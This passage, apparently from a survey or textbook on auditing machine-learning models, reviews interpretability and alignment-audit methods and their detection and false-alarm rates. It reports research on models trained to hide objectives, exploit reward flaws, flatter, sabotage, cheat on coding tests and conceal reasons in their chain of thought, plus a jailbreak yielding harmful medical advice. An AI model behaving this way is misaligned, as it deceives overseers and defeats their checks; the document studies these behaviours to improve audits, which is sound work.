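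To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another in the small language model Gemma 2 2B. For a swap from Texas to California, they would suppress the groups for Texas, Dallas and Austin and amplify the corresponding California groups. As a control, they used random internal features from the same layers.

| Task | Pairs tested | Successful swaps, labelled groups | Successful swaps, random features |
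|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book containing a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A swap counted as successful if any of seven combinations of groups worked, after a search for the right strength. The random features got the same kind of search, so searching can't explain the gap. The results show that the labels identify features that can change the answer, but each task used a single sentence template. A claim about how the model recalls state capitals would need to be tested on differently worded questions, including ones that people ask in practice.

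Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate both the grouping and the description. For each prompt, ADAG records how much each input token contributed to an internal unit's activation and how much the unit contributed to each likely output token. It compares two units on both lists, using cosine similarity, and combines the results with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × (input similarity) × (output similarity) / (input similarity + output similarity).

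If two units have an input similarity of 0.9 but an output similarity of 0.1, their combined similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. ADAG treats negative similarities as zero, so units that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions rarely end up in the same group. It averages the combined similarity over prompts and then applies spectral clustering, the family of methods SpRAy uses for heatmaps. In the state capitals task, at most 0.1% of the pairs of units within ADAG's groups had fully opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% for standard clustering methods.

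One language model then describes each group, and another predicts the group's scores from the description alone. For eight groups in the state capitals task, the average correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs. With descriptions written by humans, the averages were 0.78 and 0.65. Arora and colleagues also report finding groups in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that were responsible for a *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that produced harmful medical advice. They report that they could use these groups to steer the model's behaviour.

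ADAG averages the similarity between two units over only the prompts where both appear in the graph. Two units that appear together in one prompt out of 100, and behave alike there, get the same similarity as two that behave alike in all 100. An auditor should therefore report how many prompts support each group. ADAG also scores descriptions on the prompts used to write them, so the scores give little evidence of how well a description holds for new prompts.

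### Pooling over rephrasings

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) looks for the internal features involved in a particular fact. Friedman and Song alter a model's weights to change the fact, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then compare its attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after. The raw comparison is noisy. Across 500 altered facts, 94% of the internal features in the new graphs counted as newly active. Friedman and Song then discarded changes no larger than those on prompts about related, unaltered facts, which left 14%.

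A single phrasing adds noise of its own, so their software can also pool results over several phrasings of one fact. For each phrasing, it adds up a feature's scores over all token positions and divides by the median for that phrasing. It drops any feature whose activation rises on some phrasings and falls on others. It then combines the scores Φ₁ to Φₘ from *m* phrasings with a power mean:

pooled score = ((Φ₁^*ρ* + … + Φₘ^*ρ*) / *m*)^(1/*ρ*).

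Setting *ρ* to ½ gives a score called Breadth, which rewards features that recur across phrasings. Setting it to 2 gives Peak, which rewards features that score very highly on any one phrasing. The table shows three invented features with the same ordinary mean.

| Feature | Scores on three phrasings | Ordinary mean | Breadth | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 4, 4, 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
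| C | 9, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

For feature C, Breadth is the square of (3 + 0 + 0)/3, or 1, and Peak is the square root of (81 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 5.2. Breadth ranks A first and C last, while Peak reverses the order. An auditor who wants features connected to the fact itself should start with Breadth. Peak is more useful for finding features that respond to a particular wording.

Friedman and Song released this pooling tool without evaluating it. Neither score measures prevalence, because the phrasings all concern one fact and are not a random sample of the questions people ask. The rule about rising and falling activations could also discard a feature whose effect depends on the wording.

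### The model's own reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is a per-example explanation that anyone can read without access to the model's internals. But training mostly rewards the answer, so the written reasons may not be the ones the answer depended on.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, review two kinds of test of a model's written reasoning. In one, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert errors into it, and the answer often stays the same, which shows only that the model didn't need those exact steps. In the other, they put a biased hint in the prompt, and the model follows the hint without mentioning it. The second result is more serious for an auditor because the model leaves out the reason its answer changed. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in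 which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from a target answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it.

Collecting more stated reasons doesn't solve this, because the same reason can be missing every time. In the loan study described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 rarely cited religion when changing the applicant's religion flipped its decision, so an auditor who counted mentions of religion would have underestimated its effect. Stated reasons are a good source of hypotheses, but a factor's absence from them is very weak evidence that the model doesn't depend on it.

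### Merging rules for a language-model judge

Companies increasingly use language models as judges, for example to decide whether a message is harmful. A judge is easier to audit because it chooses from a short list of verdicts. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) introduced GloVE, which combines explanations of single verdicts into a set of general rules.

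Each local explanation lists reasons for the verdict and reasons against it. For example, one judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish before cooking them. The explanation was that the message was harmful *because* of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, *despite* the culinary context and genuine inquiry. To produce an explanation, a separate language model proposes reasons for each possible verdict, LIME finds the words that most affected the judge, and another language model keeps only the reasons that those words support.

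GloVE then merges the local explanations:

1. Treat each reason as a node, and link the reasons for and against a verdict that appear in the same explanation.
2. Find a cluster of similar reasons for the same verdict, and ask a language model for several possible labels.
3. Calculate the probability that each reason entails each label. "Stabbing", for example, entails "violence".
4. Choose the label that the most reasons entail with a probability above a threshold, and merge only those reasons.
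5. Repeat, then turn each remaining reason and its links into a rule with exceptions.

The entailment check prevents a label from covering reasons that don't fit it, but not from being too broad. "Stabbing" and "cutting off heads" both entail "violence", but they also entail "physical action", which would be useless as a rule. The formal guarantee also weakens with each round of merging. At a threshold of 0.9, five rounds multiply it by 0.9^5, or about 0.59.

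Gajcin and colleagues tested how well the rules predicted the judges' verdicts on seven datasets. For the judge Granite Guardian, GloVE's rules matched 71% to 98% of verdicts, while rules from an earlier method, GELPE, matched 22% to 71%. Results for Llama Guard were mixed, with GELPE more accurate on several datasets. Accuracy can be misleading, though. On BeaverTails, both methods matched 73% of Llama Guard's verdicts, but GloVE had an F1 score of 0.70 and GELPE only 0.16. F1 is low when a method misses most of the cases it should find, so GELPE probably found few of the messages that Llama Guard flagged.

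Rules can predict the judge's verdicts well even if those verdicts depend on other reasons. A different language model supplies the reasons, and the check links them to influential words but doesn't test whether changing a reason would change the verdict. An auditor could test the culinary exception by adding and removing a cooking context in a random sample of flagged messages. In Gajcin and colleagues' user study, people's understanding of the judge improved only marginally.

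### Translating activations into text

Natural-language autoencoders produce a written description of a model's internal state. In the method of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a copy of the language model, called the verbalizer, receives the activations *h* from one layer at one token and writes a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training minimises

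‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction. The trained versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in this formula requires readable text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer on ordinary summaries and then penalise it for moving too far from that style.

Researchers used the descriptions in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. This hypothesis led the researchers to inspect the training data, where they found evidence for it in faulty examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

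The descriptions also contain false details, such as a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes, and found that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. This is a simple way to combine explanations, but the repeated claims are not independent, because a bias in the verbalizer could produce the same mistake at every token.

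Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows that a description identifies an internal state, not that it explains what the state does. In their example, a description links a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activations. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news wouldn't lower the score, nor would replacing it with a false claim that led to the same reconstruction.

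One objection is that editing a description can change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of a planned rhyme, replaced "rabbit" and related words with "mouse" and its equivalents, and steered the model using the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. The rhyme changed about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection but point out that the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score.

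Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. According to Šekrst and Geld, removing true claims did more damage on average than removing false ones, which suggests that the score favours truth to some extent. But all of these claims were about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it.

Šekrst and Geld's most important point for auditors is about beliefs that the model doesn't state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned being tested more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after they made the test prompts more realistic. This shows that some internal state tracks the difference. The state could be a belief about being tested, as the descriptions suggest, or it could represent artificial wording. Šekrst and Geld want claims that identify a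 state to be kept separate from claims about its role, and claims about its role to be marked as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them.

There seems to be no direct reply to their argument yet, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. Two earlier papers address parts of the problem. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks whether each claim is true of the activations, but by design does not assess whether the explanation describes what the model computes next. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training helps descriptions predict behaviour but also increases unsupported details. Chen instead trained the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that fit a description, which kept the gains in prediction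 and limited the increase in unsupported details. Better-supported descriptions would give auditors better hypotheses, but auditors would still need to test what each state does.

Counting descriptions doesn't give the prevalence of a belief either. Like a human reader of heatmaps, the verbalizer can miss real cases and raise false alarms. Correcting the count requires both error rates, which nobody can measure directly for a belief the model never states.

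## Testing audit methods on models with known dependences

An auditor who runs a method on a model and finds nothing has learned very little unless they know the method's *detection rate*, which is how often it finds dependences that exist. Researchers can measure this rate by training a known dependence, called a *planted dependence*, into test models and running the method on them. They can measure its *false-alarm rate* by running it on models without the dependence. Success stories like the copyright tag on the horse photos show that a method can work, but they don't measure either rate.

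### How to plant a dependence

A fair test has six steps:

1. Pick a feature and a class, and add the feature to every training example of that class. In a model that estimates a child's age group from an X-ray, this could mean pasting a hospital's tag onto every image from one age group.
2. Train one model on these data, and train a clean twin on the same data without the link between the tag and the age group.
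3. Confirm by intervention that only the first model relies on the tag. Add it to new images and count how many predictions move to the linked age group.
4. Repeat this with other features, strengths and training runs, because a single pair of models gives only one hit or miss.
5. Give the models to an auditor in random order, without saying which ones have a planted dependence or how many do.
6. Count a detection only if the auditor names the planted feature. Count a false alarm if the auditor reports a dependence in a clean twin and an intervention doesn't confirm it.

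The check in the last step matters because the twin, though free of the planted feature, may have learned other dependences from ordinary data. An auditor who reports one of those is correct.

The auditor should also run the method on inputs that lack the feature, since real audit data may lack it too.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran this kind of test with X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photos of dogs. They planted three features: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. To confirm each dependence, they took images that lacked the feature and that the model did not assign to the linked class. Then

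spurious score = the share of these images that the model assigns to the linked class after the researchers add the feature.

If adding a tag moves 360 of 400 such X-rays into the linked age group, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as dependent if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three features. They left out all models in between, so their results cover only strong dependences, and weaker ones are probably harder to find.

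They compared heatmaps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Their three measures were:

- *Known signal*: how closely the dependent model's heatmap for an image with the feature matches an ideal heatmap that highlights only the feature. A high value is good.
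- *Unknown signal*: how closely the two models' heatmaps match for an image without the feature. A high value is bad, because nothing in the heatmap would alert an auditor.
- *False alarm*: how closely the two models' heatmaps match for an image with the feature. A high value is bad, because the clean model looks dependent.

The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Planted feature and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
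|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was present, but none reliably revealed the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag for the clean model, which ignored it. The clean model's heatmaps for tagged images had similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal heatmap for a model that depends on the tag. An auditor who suspected the tag could therefore wrongly conclude that the clean model depended on it.

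The central finding is that explanations of inputs without the spurious feature look alike for both models, so an auditor who doesn't suspect the feature gets no warning. This is partly because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. But the heatmap results support the finding less strongly than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. Only Guided Backprop had high similarity on the unknown-signal measure for the tag. The other three methods had weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so their heatmaps did differ between the two models. Some of that difference may come from training two networks separately, and comparing pairs of clean models would show how much. An auditor without a clean model for comparison couldn't see the difference anyway.

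The concept tests are better evidence. Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV, which scores concepts that the auditor chooses, with ordinary medical concepts such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores did not differ significantly between dependent and clean models for any of the three planted features. When they added the tag or the stripes to the list of concepts, TCAV revealed the dependence, but it still performed poorly on the blur. ACE finds concepts automatically, but its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

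They also tested influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected the model's error on a given input. These can reveal the tag if the auditor picks a tagged X-ray and notices that the most influential training images also have tags. But a common quality measure, the share of influential images that come from the right class, improved when the model depended on the tag, which could give an auditor false confidence.

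### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible spurious features. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Dependent model, no warning | Dependent model, warning |
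|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who were warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the dependent model. Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV scores lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they made people slightly more cautious. Influential training images had the same effect on the clean model, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. One-point differences need careful interpretation, though, because people who were warned but saw only predictions rated the dependent model above the clean one.

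### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether explanations contain information about an unknown dependence even if people don't notice it. They used images of simple computer-generated shapes and planted a small square in the corner, a stripe or random noise in them. For each planted feature, they trained 100 networks that depended on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 of each to predict which kind of network an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means it did no better than guessing.

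Across all images, accuracy ranged from 57% to 100%. The table shows the hardest case, images that lacked the planted feature and came from classes with no link to it.

| Shapes and planted feature | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, corner square | 59% | 86% | 58% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 61% | 71% | 65% |
| 3D shapes, corner square | 100% | 62% | 56% |
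| 3D shapes, noise | 98% | 65% | 57% |

For the 3D shapes, the classifier could nearly always identify a dependent network from a heatmap in which a person would see nothing unusual.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a serious flaw in the similarity measures. They simulated an ideal heatmap method and one that produced pure noise, and the two scored almost the same on the unknown-signal measure, at 0.991 for the ideal method and 0.996 for the noise. But the classifier's accuracy was 82% for the ideal method and 51% for the noise.

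The two studies are compatible because they gave the detector different amounts of help. The people in Adebayo and colleagues' study had to judge a model without knowing what a dependent one looks like. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier had learned from 140 networks with known answers, half of them dependent on the feature being tested, and it didn't have to name that feature. An auditor who has never thought of hospital tags won't have 70 tag-dependent networks to train a classifier on. A stricter test would be to train the classifier on networks that depend on a planted square and test it on networks that depend on a planted stripe. If it still worked, auditors could use it as a general warning of dependence, though they would still have to identify the feature.

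### An agent that forms its own suspicions

An automated agent can edit and generate images until it finds something that changes the output, so it depends less on what the audit data contain. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built one called SAIA, which uses a language model to run experiments on an image model:

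1. It proposes a feature that the model might use, such as a classroom background for recognising teachers.
2. It edits or generates images to test the idea, and revises the idea until it reaches a conclusion.
3. A separate language model writes descriptions of new images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right, and an image generator produces them.
4. If the two sets' scores aren't far enough apart, SAIA looks for the reason and starts again, for up to ten rounds. It usually stops after two to four.

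To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 types of dependence. They built each model by combining two existing detectors rather than by training it. One detector finds the object, such as a bird, and the other checks for a condition, such as a beach. If the condition is missing, the combined model cuts the object's score by a set fraction. With a cut of 90%, a bird that scores 0.8 on a beach would score 0.08 in a forest.

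SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than those of three simpler methods, one of which used ten agents that did not check their conclusions. But the advantage was modest. When a language model compared the descriptions with the true dependence, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time for strong dependences, where 50% would mean no difference.

Some models depended on two features. When a model needed both, such as a wooden bench *and* a beach, SAIA found both in 80% of cases. When either was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. An auditor should therefore keep looking after finding one dependence. The rates are rough because there were only five models of each kind.

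Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models. According to its reports, CLIP recognises scientists partly by traditional laboratory settings, and a version of YOLOv8 trained for autonomous driving relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

### Blind audits of language models

In 2025, Anthropic asked teams of researchers to audit a language model that it had trained to pursue an objective and keep it secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective, which involved exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model. Four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the objective.

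AI agents can repeat this audit exercise from the same starting point as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the model's training data were key, but outside auditors often have neither. Anthropic had also used this exercise while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

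Another of Anthropic's agents writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. Its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. This is a different task, but the gap between 88% and 42% fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that knowing what to look for helps a great deal.

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a test that didn't rely on a single model. They planted 14 behaviours in a Llama model, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or praising only Anthropic's researchers. They planted each in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

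| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the agent dictates the start of the reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| One of these three without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
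| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model mattered because the agent used its tools badly. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Some tools did harm by creating false leads. For example, steering toward honesty made models report faults they didn't have.

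Even good evidence didn't guarantee success. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found internal features for the format of such problems, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

How the audited models were trained affected the agent's success more than most tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had first learned from demonstrations and then undergone training that explicitly penalised confessions. No tool raised the success rate on them by more than 2.1 points over ordinary chat. A model newer than Claude Haiku 4.5 might use the same tools much better, so auditors should measure these rates again for the agent they plan to use.

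### False alarms on clean models

All 130 models in SAIA and all 56 in AuditBench have a planted dependence or behaviour, so neither benchmark can measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often an auditor reports one in a model without a planted one. That rate matters because an auditor who always guessed "flattery" would be right about every flattering model.

The false-alarm rate can be very high. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour. When the prompt forbade the model from denying that it had goals, the auditor wrongly reported something hidden 92% of the time. With two other prompts, the false-alarm rate was 51% and 47%. The false reports typically described a vague goal of maximising user engagement, which could fit almost any chatbot. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*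 (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind game in which human auditors also made this mistake, initially flagging all three harmless models as hiding something.

A later exercise went better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an auditing agent correctly classified all five within two hours. Five models are too few to rule out a poor method. A method that detects only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three 5% of the time, and one that flags 78% of harmless models would still clear both 5% of the time.

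On its own, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence did not show up in its summaries or average scores. Suppose 5 of 2,100 conversations show sabotage and score 10, and the rest score 2. The average is 2.02, almost the same as for a harmless model. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

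### What a hit or a miss is worth

Suppose a method has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. An auditor can use these rates to update the odds that a dependence exists:

odds after a hit = odds before × (0.6 / 0.2) = odds before × 3

odds after a miss = odds before × (0.4 / 0.8) = odds before × 0.5

| Chance of a dependence before the test | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
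| 10% | 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 80% | 92% | 67% |

We can check the first row with 1,000 hypothetical models, of which 100 have the dependence. The method flags 60 of those 100 and 180 of the 900 without it. Only 60 of the 240 flagged models, or 25%, have the dependence. Of the 760 models it doesn't flag, 40 have it, or about 5%.

A hit is therefore a reason to run an intervention, but it doesn't establish the dependence by itself. A miss halves the odds that the dependence exists, but it may still be more likely than not if the auditor had good reason to suspect it. With a detection rate of 22%, the rate for the hardest AuditBench models, a miss would lower a 50% chance of a dependence only to 44%, even if the method never raised a false alarm.

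Lowering the false-alarm rate makes hits much more informative. If the rate were 5% instead of 20%, a hit would raise a 10% chance to 57%. One way to lower it is to count only reports that name a specific feature and survive an intervention.

Repeating the same method helps less than the formula suggests. Two independent misses would lower a 50% chance to 20%, but misses on the same model are usually not independent. In one group of AuditBench models, the agent found a model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, but in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that use a helper model. After a miss, switching to a different kind of tool is better than repeating the same one.

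The rates are also uncertain. If a method finds 12 of 20 planted dependences and flags 4 of 20 clean models, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 39% to 78% for detection and 8% to 42% for false alarms. Depending on where the true rates fall within those intervals, a hit could multiply the odds that a dependence is real by nearly 10 or leave them almost unchanged.

### Do planted dependences resemble natural ones?

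Planted dependences may be easier to find than those a model picks up by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal state, while a natural problem may be spread more widely. In image models, researchers often plant a feature that matches the label perfectly and keep only the models that rely on it heavily. A planted dependence, like a backdoor, may therefore be much stronger than a natural one.

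Planted dependences can also be harder to find than accidental ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess their behaviour, whereas a model that had accidentally learned to prefer formal loan applications would not have had this training. Detection rates from models that hide their behaviour may therefore underestimate how often audits would find ordinary spurious features.

SAIA's benchmark models also differ from natural models because each consists of two separate detectors and a rule for combining them. This makes them suitable for testing methods that only observe outputs, but they provide little evidence about whether a heatmap or a concept method would find a dependence that a single network had learned.

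One alternative is to use dependences that researchers have already found in ordinary models. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, looked for these in networks trained on ImageNet. Their networks divide an image into 196 patches. For each patch, Kang and colleagues removed it and recorded how far the network's confidence in the correct label fell. They then compared the patches outside a box around the object with those inside it:

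average index = (average fall for patches outside the box) / (average fall for patches inside)

maximum index = (largest fall for a patch outside) / (largest fall for a patch inside)

A value above 1 means that the surroundings had more influence than the object. Suppose 100 patches lie outside the box. Removing one of them, a watermark, lowers confidence by 0.2, and removing any of the others has no effect. Removing a patch inside the box lowers confidence by 0.004 on average and by 0.02 at most. The average index is 0.5, which suggests that the network relies on the object, but the maximum index is 10, which reveals the watermark's influence.

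Kang and colleagues found that several networks relied strongly on cues such as watermarks and backgrounds for many images in some ImageNet classes. Networks with the same design also differed substantially in this reliance, depending on how they were trained. A benchmark that plants every dependence with the same training method would miss this variation.

Natural cases have their own bias, because researchers know only about the dependences that earlier methods found. A patch outside the box isn't necessarily spurious, since water can be a reasonable clue that an object is a boat. A model with a known natural dependence may also have others that nobody has found, so researchers can use it to measure detection but can't reliably count false alarms. Testing a method on models with natural dependences and on models with planted dependences of several strengths would show whether its detection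 rate remains as high outside the conditions in which its developers tuned it.

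## Cherry-picked and manipulated explanations

Detection rates like those in the previous section apply when an auditor runs a method properly and reports everything it finds. But the people who report explanations often prefer a particular conclusion. A researcher may publish only the clearest examples, and a company with dozens of valid explanations for one decision may release only the least embarrassing. Both are *cherry-picking*, which means reporting explanations selected because they suit a conclusion, without disclosing the selection. A company may also build a model or an explanation tool that misleads. Disclosing every explanation would prevent cherry-picking but not this kind of manipulation, because every explanation could be misleading.

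### Showing only the clearest examples

Suppose only 10% of a method's explanations look sensible. A researcher who runs it on 100 inputs has a 98% chance of getting at least five sensible explanations, which is enough to fill a figure. If the researcher instead drew five inputs at random and showed all five, the chance that every explanation would look sensible is 1 in 100,000. The table gives the chance of having five sensible explanations to show.

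| Share of explanations that look sensible | 5 inputs tried | 20 inputs tried | 100 inputs tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 4% | 98% |
| 50% | 3% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a researcher tries five random inputs, getting five sensible explanations is about 59,000 times as likely when the method works 90% of the time as when it works 10% of the time. If the researcher tries 100 inputs and shows only five sensible explanations, finding those five is almost equally likely at either rate, so they are almost no evidence of how well the method works. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the researcher reports how many inputs they tried.

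Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that inspecting visualisations by eye can lead researchers to select examples that exaggerate a feature, intentionally or not. An attractive picture also gives people a strong feeling of understanding, whether or not it is accurate. They want researchers to state a falsifiable hypothesis and measure how often it holds.

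*Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for studying the inside of neural networks, calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". Cherry-picking makes methods look better than they are, and it may also steer the field toward methods that can explain only simple parts of a network. The survey says single successes are useful as illustrations, but it recommends evaluating methods on tasks sampled at random or chosen to be difficult, and saying so if a method works only in limited cases. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged such limits when they disclosed their success rate with attribution graphs.

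### Many valid explanations for one decision

Companies often have stronger reasons than researchers to cherry-pick explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish between cooperative and adversarial contexts in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Developers debugging their own model all want the most informative explanation. A bank that expects a rejected applicant to contest the decision would rather give an explanation that nobody can use against it.

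The bank can also choose from many explanations of the same decision. The German Credit dataset describes loan applicants by 20 features, and Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person with a common type of model. The bank can also choose the model, the explanation method and the method's settings. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both.

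Some methods also need a reference dataset to compare the applicant with, and the choice of dataset alone can remove a feature from the explanation. The table shows Ana's SHAP scores for refusal by the hypothetical lender, computed against each of three reference groups.

| Reference group | Income | Postcode | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | +0.42 | +0.39 | −0.07 |
| Applicants earning less than £30,000 | 0 | +0.60 | 0 |
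| Applicants in listed postcodes | +0.63 | 0 | −0.07 |

All three rows show correct scores for the same decision under the same rule. In the last row, postcode scores zero because everyone in the reference group has the same postcode status as Ana, so revealing hers changes nothing. The lender could defend this choice of reference group by saying it compared her with her neighbours. An auditor who receives SHAP scores should therefore always ask what the reference group was.

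### Defining cherry-picking by a declared ranking

With so many valid explanations available, it isn't obvious which one the provider should have given. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, propose an answer for counterfactuals. The provider first settles on the models and methods that generate the candidates, and on a rule for ranking them that leaves no ties. Then, for an input *x*,

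explanation *e* is cherry-picked if its rank among all the candidates for *x* is greater than 1.

In their example, Bob's model rejects Alice's loan application. Bob tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. This is true, and Alice gets the loan two years later, after a raise. But the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. Bob had said that he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible. The explanation he gave changes two features and the one he withheld changes only gender, so he broke his own rule to hide the model's dependence on gender.

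Bob could have avoided this by declaring his ranking afterwards. Hinns and colleagues illustrate this trick with another applicant, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and a €25,000 income. The model would accept any of five altered versions of her.

| Version | Income | Gender | Employment | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
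| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

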